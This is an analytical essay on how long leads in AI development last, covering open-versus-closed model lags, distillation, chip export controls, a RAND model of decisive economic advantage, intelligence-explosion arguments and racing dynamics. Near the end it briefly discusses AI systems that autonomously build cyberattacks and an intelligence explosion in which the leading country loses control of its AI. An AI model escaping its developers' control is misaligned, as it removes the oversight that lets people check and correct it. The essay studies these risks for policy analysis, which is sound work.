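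People who debate this question often overlook that an advance can have a very large total effect even if its value appears gradually, as developers use more compute. Someone who tried the Transformer in 2017 only on very small models would have found it several times better than an LSTM, but could not have achieved the 352-fold gain with the computers of the time. By the time anyone could, the design had been public for years and every major laboratory was using it.

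The Transformer isn't a perfect example, because an advantage of 77 in 2017 would already have been very large. If Google had kept the design secret, it might have built a considerable lead. But that lead would have grown over several years, giving rivals time to notice that something had changed.

Measured progress of this kind can continue without new ideas. The compute used for notable models has grown about fourfold a year, and at that rate the Transformer's efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63 percent a year even if nobody improves the design. The same models would show no progress if they were compared with an ordinary Transformer. A smooth graph of rising efficiency may therefore reflect one large invention followed by years of increased spending on compute.

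Gains that depend on compute also favour whoever has the most compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for very small training runs, methods have become only about 20 times more efficient since 2012, which is less than chips improve in a decade. A small team could invent a method as important as the Transformer but lack the compute to show that it was better. A rich laboratory is more likely to discover the method's value, but usually gradually, through a series of larger and larger training runs.

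### When steady progress looks like a jump

Whether progress looks sudden also depends on what people measure. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in an obscure journal, while its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society, even though the rate of improvement has not changed.

Pass-or-fail tasks have the same effect. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. If each new model makes a third as many mistakes as the one before, so that the error rate per step falls from 9 percent to 3, 1, 0.33 and 0.11 percent, the chance of finishing the task rises from almost zero to 5, 37, 72 and 90 percent. Someone who tested only the first and last models would see an ability appear suddenly. Similarly, if a model is the first to break into a test network, its ability may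 have jumped, or it may have improved steadily until it reached the level required. Partial scores, such as the number of stages each model completed, would help distinguish the two.

Yudkowsky could reasonably answer that passing is what matters. An attack that takes down a country's network does the same damage even if the attacker's skill had been rising smoothly. But the cause of the jump affects how soon rivals catch up. A competitor six months behind should pass about six months later if the first model passed because of steady improvement that everyone shares, but it may keep failing for a long time if the first model relied on a secret insight.

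## How long do leads in AI last?

A year after Google published the Transformer, OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory, used it in its first GPT language model. By the end of 2022, ChatGPT had made OpenAI rather than Google the best-known name in AI. By the end of 2023, all eight of the Transformer's inventors had left Google. One went to OpenAI and the other seven founded companies.

OpenAI's lead shrank in turn. According to Fortune (2026), investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, after valuing OpenAI at $852 billion in March. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described OpenAI as "playing catch-up". Valuations reflect expected profits as well as the quality of today's models, but investors no longer assumed that the first company to reach a mass audience would keep its advantage.

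### The 2023 forecast

In 2023, Anthropic told investors that nobody would catch up with the makers of the best models of 2025 and 2026. The company was then trying to raise $300 million at a valuation of $4.1 billion, according to AIwire (2023), which cited documents that TechCrunch had obtained.

Those years are nearly over, and several companies are close together at the top. In October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index with 169 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. According to Epoch AI, Google had not been so close to the lead since February. In November Anthropic raised the record to 174 with Claude Fable 5.2.

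The forecast concerns the generations of models after 2026, so it could still come true. Anthropic may also have meant that only newcomers, not established rivals such as OpenAI, would be unable to catch up. But Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, two Chinese companies that make leading open-weight models, were newcomers that started in 2023, the year of the forecast.

### From points to months

A lead of five points means little by itself, so researchers convert it into time by asking how long ago the leader had the follower's current score. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each major open-weight model, he looked for the first publicly available closed model (one whose developer keeps the parameters private) that scored at least as high. The lag is the number of days between the two releases.

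On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points and Claude Fable 5.2 had 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level on 1 September, so the lag was 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. It was 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot released Kimi's parameters. It would be 52 days if the count stopped on 23 October, when Kimi first became available through Moonshot's online service (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

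Moonshot is 93 days behind, but it may not catch up in 93 days. Its next model has to gain 31 points to match Fable 5.2, which would take about three months at 10 points a month or about six months at 5. Meanwhile, Anthropic continues to improve its own models.

Epoch AI averages open models' lag behind closed ones over every day in a period, which smooths out the sudden drops when new models appear. It also allows for uncertainty by recalculating the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results. An open model counts as level with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. By this rule, the average lag from January to May 2026 was four months. It rises to six months if the open model's best-estimate score must be higher than the closed model's.

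Kimi K2.6 shows how much the rule matters. When it was released in April 2026, it scored 151.6, below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released five months earlier. By the strict rule, Kimi was at least five months behind. But the plausible range for its score was 148 to 159, so it may have been as good as some models much newer than Gemini 3 Pro.

Other researchers have applied the same idea to computer security. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only security tests. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 in October 2026, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (157), released in March, and GPT-5.5 (162), released in April. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute gave an earlier model, GLM-5.2, 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated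 networks to break into.

| Source | Ability | Date | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the strict rule |
| Barry | Computer security | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | July 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | July 2026 | Nearly 7 months |

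These lags show no clear trend. Open models' lag in hacking has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI found through most of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap averaged three months between 2023 and October 2025 and has since widened slightly.

### Why the gap depends on the skill

A follower can match the leader at one skill and be far behind at a closely related one. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own figures comparing GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher on a test of finding security flaws (84.5 percent to 83.8) but much lower on a test of turning flaws into working attacks (54.4 percent to 78.0). In another test, it built 130 attacks in the time Mythos 5 took to build 247.

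Long tasks also magnify small differences between models. One of AISI's simulated attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. A model with a 98 percent chance of succeeding at each step would complete the whole attack 52 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a model with a 95 percent chance at each step. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 had stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or because it could not sustain a long plan.

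The measured gap also depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on public ones, but eight to ten months behind on those with secret questions. Developers can train towards a public test, and Epoch AI suspects that makers of open models do this more aggressively. When Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, such as data analysis and graphic design, the open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

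The gap between open and closed models is also different from the gap between China and the United States. The best American open-weight model in early December, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed leaders and so about three months behind Kimi. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) points out that some Chinese companies now keep their best models closed, and it puts the leading American systems "at least several months" ahead of the Chinese ones.

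### How advances reach rivals

Everyone could use the Transformer as soon as it was published. OpenAI disclosed less about its first reasoning model, o1-preview, which it released in September 2024. It said that it had used reinforcement learning but did not publish the details, and it hid the full reasoning from users. DeepSeek still managed to release an open-weight reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, which by Raschka's count was 130 days after o1-preview.

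DeepSeek also published its training method, reinforcement learning with rewards for correct final answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. Much of the value of OpenAI's secret may therefore have been the knowledge that such training worked at all. *How far behind is open-source AI?* put DeepSeek's previous leading model, released only a month before R1, 9.8 months behind. That figure comes from a different index, but such a large drop in the lag suggests that copying one idea can close much of a gap.

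OpenAI soon accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means sending a rival's model many questions and fine-tuning one's own model to imitate the answers. According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to distill American models. Distillation probably copies some skills better than others. In the experiment by Huan and colleagues, imitating a larger model's solutions made Qwen much better at mathematics but worse at programming and following instructions.

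The Chinese commentator She Zongming doubts that distillation explains most of China's progress. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026), he points out that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved even after American companies had strengthened their defences. Moonshot, which develops Kimi, credits the earlier jump to Kimi K3 to its own inventions, including a new form of attention. Moonshot has an interest in saying so, and it could have collected American models' answers before the defences improved. But copying alone wouldn't explain new designs that American companies had not published.

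Employees who change jobs take ideas with them, including unpublished knowledge such as which experiments failed. Former senior OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and it overtook OpenAI in valuation five years later.

Rivals can also make the same discovery independently. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent, a quantity defined for a square table of numbers, grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

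Two companies thus announced, on the same day, that they had solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for over 40 years. They may not have solved it at the same time, because OpenAI could have had its proof for weeks and published only when Anthropic did. The two companies also don't always get the same results together, and three days earlier Anthropic alone had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But if two laboratories have similar models and work on the same problems, one will not delay the other for long by keeping a result secret.

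Theft is potentially the fastest way to close a lead, because a thief who copies a trained model needs only the computers to run it. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and in about a week somebody had posted the parameters online. Stolen hardware secrets take longer to use, because the thief still has to build the hardware. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres.

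### What slows rivals down

Chips are much harder to spread than ideas. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing capacity installed worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The American government restricts exports to China of the best chips and the machines that make them. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei, China's main chip designer, would produce only 4 percent as much computing capacity as the American company NVIDIA in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027.

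Chinese companies can still get access to restricted chips despite the export controls. Prosecutors have accused three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced chips to China. Chinese companies also rent restricted chips in data centres in Southeast Asia. They can do this because the law covers selling the chips but not using them remotely.

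A shortage of compute limits what a company can do with a model even after training it. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because it couldn't meet demand. Releasing the parameters partly solved this problem, since other companies could then run Kimi on their own machines.

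Catching up seems to need much less compute than leading. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. That is about one-eleventh of its rough estimate for GPT-5 and less than one-eightieth of its estimate for xAI's Grok 4, both released in the summer of 2025. Kimi scored 148 on the general index, GPT-5 scored 150 and Grok 4 scored 147. But the estimates leave out failed experiments, and if Moonshot trained on answers from rivals' models, it also benefited from its rivals' compute. Even so, the estimates help explain why a large shortage of compute has so far caused delays of months rather than years. A shortage could matter more for advances whose benefits grow with compute, as the Transformer's did.

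Secrecy works best for things that outsiders can't see. Rivals can query a public model, but they can't read the records of how millions of customers use it. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories may gain a clear technical advantage by training directly on such feedback. More customers would then improve the model, which would attract more customers.

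Leading AI companies have to keep improving their models to stay profitable. Anthropic reportedly agreed to pay xAI $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity until May 2029. That is $15 billion a year, more than three times the valuation Anthropic hoped for in 2023. The customers who pay for this can leave once a cheaper model is good enough. On one of AISI's simulated networks, a full-length attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the two cheaper models got less far. Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep becoming able to do new and more valuable tasks.

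### Anthropic's case for a longer lead

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic argued that the United States could turn its lead of several months into one of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It reasoned that a country with more compute can train larger models and run more experiments, which lead to better methods. As AI systems do more of the research themselves, more compute also produces more research. In Anthropic's account, Chinese laboratories have kept up through talented researchers, smuggled or rented chips, and distillation, and would fall behind if the United States stopped the smuggling, renting and distillation.

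The paper describes two versions of 2028. In the first, Washington has tightened the controls, and China doesn't match that year's best American models until 2029 or 2030. In the second, Washington has done little, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. They are also cheap and widely used abroad, and China's government and companies have adopted AI faster than America's, which makes up for the slightly weaker models.

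The weakest part of the argument is the inference from more compute to a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic cites an estimate that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector under stricter controls, but it doesn't show why this would produce a lead that long. America has already received about seven times as much compute as China since 2022, and China's lag is still short. The two ratios aren't directly comparable, but the difference between them doesn't obviously imply a lead several times longer.

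On the other hand, the lag in 2026 may be a poor guide to the effect of controls on future chips. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months. If that continues for two years, the world will be adding more than six times as much per quarter as now. Controls on those chips could matter much more than the same controls did in the past.

Critics of export controls worry that the controls encourage China to make its own chips and encourage Chinese researchers to find methods that need less compute. Anthropic answers that China's government was spending heavily on chips years before the controls, and that China still can't make advanced ones in large numbers. It adds that better methods multiply the value of compute but don't replace it, and that finding them takes compute. This second answer is only partly convincing, because a laboratory can also read about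 methods that others used their compute to find.

Measurements since May don't yet show a longer lead. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its parameters came out in July, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. But new controls would take time to have an effect, so these results reflect the existing policy more than the one Anthropic wants. Anthropic also competes with the companies it wants to restrict, so its estimate deserves careful examination. The paper says that a "race" is a misleading picture, since there is no finish line after which one side has won. Whether a lead of a year or two could become permanent is a separate question.

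### The strongest models are not public

All these measurements have a serious gap because they compare only models that outsiders can test. In November 2026, Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. Her article draws on more than two dozen sources and describes employees who doubt that the companies can ever release these models safely.

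The true lead depends on how long each side waits before releasing a model:

true lead = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay.

If the public lag is three months, but the leader keeps its models private for five months and the follower for only one, the true lead is seven months. If a laboratory waits longer to release a model for safety reasons, its rivals appear to catch up even if they have made no extra progress.

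Something like this may already be happening. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that some American laboratories were slowing their releases because of security risks while Chinese ones pressed ahead. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but gave it only to selected partners, because it could build complete computer attacks by itself. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, had strong abilities of the same kind. Those five months separate two announcements. The time between the two laboratories' first working models could be longer or shorter, and Chinese companies may also have unreleased models.

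## Could a temporary lead become permanent?

The leads that outsiders can measure today last for months. They would matter far more if they grew by themselves, which could happen in two main ways. In an intelligence explosion, better AI speeds up AI research, which leads to still better AI. In an accumulation loop, wider use of AI brings its owner data and income, which the owner uses to build better models and buy more hardware. An accumulation loop can work even if AI can't do research, as long as the owner keeps reinvesting.

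### The RAND model

In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the American research organisation RAND, combined both loops in a mathematical model of two economies, a leader and a follower. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that reinforces itself until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, it doesn't imply that the leader can force anyone to do anything.

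The model tracks three gaps between the leader and the follower:

- technology (*x*), or how good each side's AI is
- deployment (*z*), or how widely each side uses AI in its economy
- hardware (*h*), or how much computing capacity each side has to run its AI

Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. A gap of 0 means that the two sides are equal, and a gap of 0.095 means that the leader is 10 percent ahead. Once any initial head start is over, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the technology and deployment gaps change at these yearly rates:

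rate of change of *x* = λ_x *x* + β*z*

rate of change of *z* = ρ*x* + λ_z *z*

The two λs describe what each gap does by itself. They are negative if the gap tends to close, for instance because the follower copies the technology. β measures how much wider use improves the technology, since developers learn from it, and ρ measures how much better technology widens its use. A lead dies out if

λ_x + λ_z < 0 and λ_x λ_z > βρ.

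When both gaps tend to close on their own, the lead grows only if the product of the two feedbacks exceeds the product of the two closing forces.

Suppose the leader starts 10 percent ahead in both technology and deployment, and both λs are −0.2. If investment adjusts quickly, the model makes the leader's income per person 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 times the follower's. With β and ρ at 0.1, the technology gap initially changes at a rate of −0.2 × 0.095 + 0.1 × 0.095 = −0.0095 a year, so it shrinks by about a tenth. With β and ρ at 0.3, it grows by about a tenth. The deployment gap does the same, and the leader's income, as a multiple of the follower's, develops as follows:

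| Year | Weak feedback (β = ρ = 0.1) | Strong feedback (β = ρ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1.07 | 1.68 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 4.1 |
| 30 | 1.01 | 46 |

The follower copies the leader equally well in both columns, and AI does not improve itself in either. With strong feedback, the lead looks harmless for ten years but is enormous after thirty. Part of this late growth comes from the equations' assumption that catching up gets no easier as the gap widens. Sytsma notes that if the follower caught up faster when it had more to copy, the gap could level off at a very large but finite size.

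A shortage of hardware slows the leader down, because it learns only from the AI it can actually run. But the leader's higher income also buys more hardware. With fast investment, this loop makes the lead grow if

βμ > λ_x (λ_h + μ),

where μ is the effect of the income gap on the hardware gap and λ_h is what the hardware gap does by itself. If λ_x is −0.1, λ_h is −0.2 and μ is 0.05, the lead grows when β is above 0.3. If the leader reinvests twice as heavily, so that μ is 0.1, it grows when β is above 0.1. A chip shortage can thus protect a rich leader from a poorer follower.

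### What the simulations found

Nobody knows how strong these effects are, so Sytsma tried wide ranges.

| Effect | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Technology gap on itself (λ_x) | −0.30 to 0.50 | How fast research loses its value; estimates for an intelligence explosion |
| Deployment gap on itself (λ_z) | −0.36 to −0.09 | The spread of smartphones |
| Hardware gap on itself (λ_h) | −0.37 to −0.10 | Building times for chip factories and data centres |
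| Income on hardware (μ) | 0.003 to 0.1 | AI investment of 0.3 to 10 percent of GDP a year |
| Use on technology (β) | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| Technology on use (ρ) | 0 to 1 | No precedent |

He ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from these ranges, and gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. In 51 percent of the simulations, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. In another 28 percent, the lead was self-reinforcing but stayed below that threshold, and the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer at the end. In the remaining 21 percent, the gap tended to close.

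In this model, the feedbacks determine whether a lead lasts, and the length of the head start mostly affects how large the lead gets. With fast investment, extending the head start from 3 to 24 months raised the share of cases with a 100-fold lead from 46 to 62 percent, but the share in which the gap was closing stayed at about 20 percent.

Of the 2,024 simulations that reached a 100-fold lead, 1,942 had an intelligence explosion, which the model represents by a positive λ_x. Reinvestment in hardware drove 80 of the others, and learning from deployment drove two. But Sytsma's choice of range built an explosion into about five-eighths of all the simulations, or roughly 2,500. Of these, 78 percent reached a 100-fold lead, compared with only 5 or 6 percent of the 1,500 or so without an explosion.

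The figure of 51 percent is therefore not an estimate of how likely dominance is, since it depends heavily on how often the model assumes an explosion. Sytsma set the top of the range by multiplying four numbers:

0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 = 0.53, which he rounded down to 0.5.

The 1.4 is the current yearly growth rate of AI software (a doubling every six months), and the 3 is the extra speed from automating research, which would make progress four times as fast. The other two numbers are assumptions that half of software progress matters for the economy and that the leader keeps a quarter of the extra speed to itself. If it kept only a tenth, the top of the range would be 0.21, and the share of simulations containing an explosion would fall from 62.5 percent to about 41 percent.

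Sytsma also tested two policies the follower could adopt once the leader was five times richer. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's chips, supply chains and infrastructure. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each policy prevented a 100-fold lead that would otherwise have occurred.

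| Policy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, medium strength | 6% | 68% |
| Denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Containment, strong | 1% | 19% |

Acting earlier helped against an explosion, but even strong denial at the earliest point tested worked only about a quarter of the time. The results without an explosion look encouraging, but a country with a fifth of the leader's income would have to limit the leader's supply of chips. Today's chip controls do the opposite, since the United States is ahead and is restricting China.

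The model also assumes that AGI can replace human labour perfectly. AI workers add to human ones, each doing the work of between 1 and 16 people, so no task requires a person. If some tasks still needed people, extra AI would bring smaller gains while human work remained important. Sytsma shows that a decisive advantage would still be possible, though its timing would probably change. The model leaves out alliances and trade in goods, and assumes that AI always does what its operators want. It is most useful for showing which conditions make a lead grow. By far the most important is whether AI can speed up its own development.

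### Can AI research speed up without more chips?

Building chip factories takes years, so the fastest intelligence explosion would have to come from better software running on existing hardware. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, imagine AI that can do everything a remote employee of a leading AI company does. Soon after building it, a company could run many times more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. Whether progress would then keep accelerating depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

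The usual measure is the return to software research, *r*. Doubling all the research ever done multiplies the efficiency of AI software by 2^*r*. If more efficient software means proportionally more automated research, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before, so doublings speed up when *r* is above 1 and slow down when it is below 1. If *r* is 2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take 8.5, 6, 4.2 and 3 months. If *r* is 0.5, they take 24, 48 and 96 months, and the explosion ends.

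Acceleration can enlarge a lead even if the follower stays the same number of months behind. In the case where *r* is 2, if the follower repeats the leader's progress exactly three months later, the leader's software is 1.2 times as efficient as the follower's after a year, twice as efficient after 34 months, and four times as efficient after 38 months. The follower is accelerating too, but the gap grows because the leader makes more progress in each three months than in the last.

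Eth and Davidson compared how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown, and concluded that *r* is probably above 1. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), finds that the published estimates fall on both sides of 1 and are very uncertain. He thinks some are too low because they assume software becomes three times as efficient each year. His own best guess is ten times (80 percent range: 2 to 50). But he also thinks all of them credit researchers with gains that came from spending more on training. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest that most of the measured gain in efficiency came from two old advances whose benefits grow with compute. If compute stopped growing, so would those benefits, however many automated researchers a company had.

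Experiments need compute as well. The crucial question, as *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains, is whether thinking can replace experiments or only add to their value. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this with a standard formula from economics:

speed of progress = [½*K*^*s* + ½*L*^*s*]^(1/*s*),

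where *K* is compute, *L* is research labour, and both equal 1 today. The number *s* measures how easily one can replace the other. If *s* is negative, they need each other. When *L* grows without limit and *K* stays at 1, the term *L*^*s* shrinks to nothing, and the speed can never exceed (½)^(1/*s*).

| *s* | Highest possible speed, compared with today |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 6 times |
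| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | No limit |

Economists' estimates for other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15. A study of American manufacturing found −0.4. If the same value held for AI research, progress could reach only about six times its present speed, even with infinitely many researchers. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that such estimates exaggerate this limit. They come from industries where the ratio of workers to machines varied by a factor of about two, and they measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. Better algorithms also mean that each experiment needs less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them.

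A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to full size count, and that better algorithms don't provide more of those. Many changes behave differently in larger models. HybridNorm, for example, broke down at 3 billion parameters. Forethought replies that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute, so companies have been able to run fewer and fewer near-full-size experiments, yet progress in algorithms hasn't slowed. This reply is reasonable, but it is much weaker if Ho is right that growing training runs produced a large part of that progress.

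Forethought places *s* between −0.2 and 0, mainly because its author finds it implausible that unlimited superhuman researchers would speed up progress by less than a factor of 10, or even 30. This judgement draws on conversations with AI researchers, but it largely assumes the point in dispute. Despite their disagreement, the two sides make similar forecasts. Forethought gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone would bring a 100,000-fold gain in less than a year. Ho, who is somewhat sceptical of an explosion, gives roughly 15 percent for a gain of that size in a year. He and Parker Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that the data behind the debate are weak. It would be useful to give researchers much less compute and measure how much their progress slows.

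### Evidence from inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives some of the most direct evidence on how much AI already helps with AI research. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its main codebase. In a survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Anthropic's best model made them four times as productive, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

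Claude improved most at tasks with a fixed goal. In one test, it had to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another project, teams of Claude agents studied how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97 percent. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the agents' result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

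Deciding what to do next was harder for Claude. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and could have chosen better, and asked models to suggest a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64 percent of the time. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

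When AI speeds up only part of a project, the rest of the work limits how fast the whole project can go. Suppose AI does 90 percent of a project 50 times faster and people do the rest at their old speed. The project then takes 0.1 + 0.9 / 50 = 0.118 of the original time, which makes it about 8.5 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI could not make it more than 10 times faster. Anthropic ran into this problem when Claude began writing code faster than people could review it.

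Anthropic says full self-improvement is not inevitable, but thinks a continued speed-up is likely, with people still setting the direction. Its evidence supports large savings of labour. The evidence provides much less information about compute, which Anthropic expects to determine how fast progress is once AI does all the research. The models have also improved since June, so the figures may be out of date, particularly those for judgement.

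### From AI research to other fields

An intelligence explosion would give its owner an advantage in medicine, engineering or war only if skill at AI research also brought skill in those fields. Anthropic expects that systems able to automate AI research "would have skills that would transfer to the rest of science". It gives no evidence for this, and transfer between subjects has been uneven so far. Practice in mathematics made Qwen better at planning but made Gemma worse at it.

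An indirect route needs less transfer. An automated AI researcher doesn't have to understand proteins to build a model that predicts their shapes, as long as it can get the data. A cheaper way of training models would help in every field that has good data or automatic scoring, such as programming and mathematics. In other fields, somebody has to collect the data first. As Anthropic points out, more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use. An intelligence explosion would therefore probably reach software and computer security long before medicine or manufacturing, and the leader might be far ahead in some fields but barely ahead in others.

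Sytsma's model does not include such a mixture. It uses a single number for the quality of all technology, and a higher number makes all work more productive. Its only allowance for gains that stay inside AI research is the assumption that half of software progress matters for the economy. The argument depends most on generality at this step, which also has the least direct evidence.

### From ability to power

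In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's technological lead in the Gulf War. If military progress ran at ten times its normal speed, roughly what he expects, a lead of two to three years would equal 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, about as much as the coalition had. A lead of three months would equal only two and a half years. For three months to equal 20 years, progress would have to run at 80 times its normal speed. His claim that a lead of mere months could be decisive therefore depends on everything that Ho and Forethought are unsure about.

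Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) object in *Against racing to AGI* that the leader's actual rival may have AI only one step behind. Very advanced AI might well give its owner complete dominance over countries with today's AI, but that is a much wider gap. If the steps in ability run from 1 to 30, a country at level 30 might easily defeat one at level 15 but be unable to defeat one at level 29. Aschenbrenner's clearest prediction, that armed forces from before superintelligence would be "hopelessly outclassed", concerns the wider gap. A single step could still be decisive, such as the first reliable way to find every nuclear submarine, but supporters of the military claim have to show that such a step exists.

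The follower can also keep the gap small through theft or sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which level 5 means protection against the best-resourced government spies, and they put AI companies at level 2 or 3. A government that can steal each new model need never fall far behind if it has the skill and the computers to use them. It could also sabotage the leader's data centres if it expected the leader to gain a decisive advantage.

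A country must turn even a large lead in AI into weapons, training and tactics before that lead can win a war. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe argued in 2023, from the history of earlier general-purpose technologies, that countries are unlikely to turn advances in AI quickly into military dominance. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's summary of this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. A better drone design gives little advantage until factories have produced thousands of the drones. Comparatively slow progress in robotics makes sudden mass production less likely, at least in the short term. Aschenbrenner answers that superintelligence would solve robotics too. If it did, the historical comparison would be much weaker, because earlier technologies could not build their own factories. But ordinary workers and machines would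 still have to build the first robot factories, which would give rivals time to respond.

Computer attacks are the main exception, because they need no factories. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026) cites reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with America's National Security Agency for offensive hacking. The same ability helps defenders, although more slowly. In the first weeks of an Anthropic security project, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software, but repairing them took longer than finding them. An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, so a lead of weeks could do serious damage. Turning that damage into lasting control of another country would be much harder, especially if that country had nuclear weapons.

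An intelligence explosion may also leave no human winner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a country has a decisive advantage only while it controls its own AI, and that very fast development makes losing control more likely. A faster explosion gives the leader a larger advantage over its rivals, but it also leaves the leader's researchers less time to check each new system before it starts designing the next.

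## How does expecting a single winner change what labs and governments do?

The belief that one winner will take everything can start a race even if it is false, because governments act on what they think the prize is and what they think their rivals believe. If the US government thinks China is racing for permanent dominance, it may race to prevent that. China may then take the American effort as proof that the prize is real.

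Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the case for racing to AGI as a game between two powers, A and B. Each cell gives A's result, then B's, and higher numbers are better.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if neither had raced.

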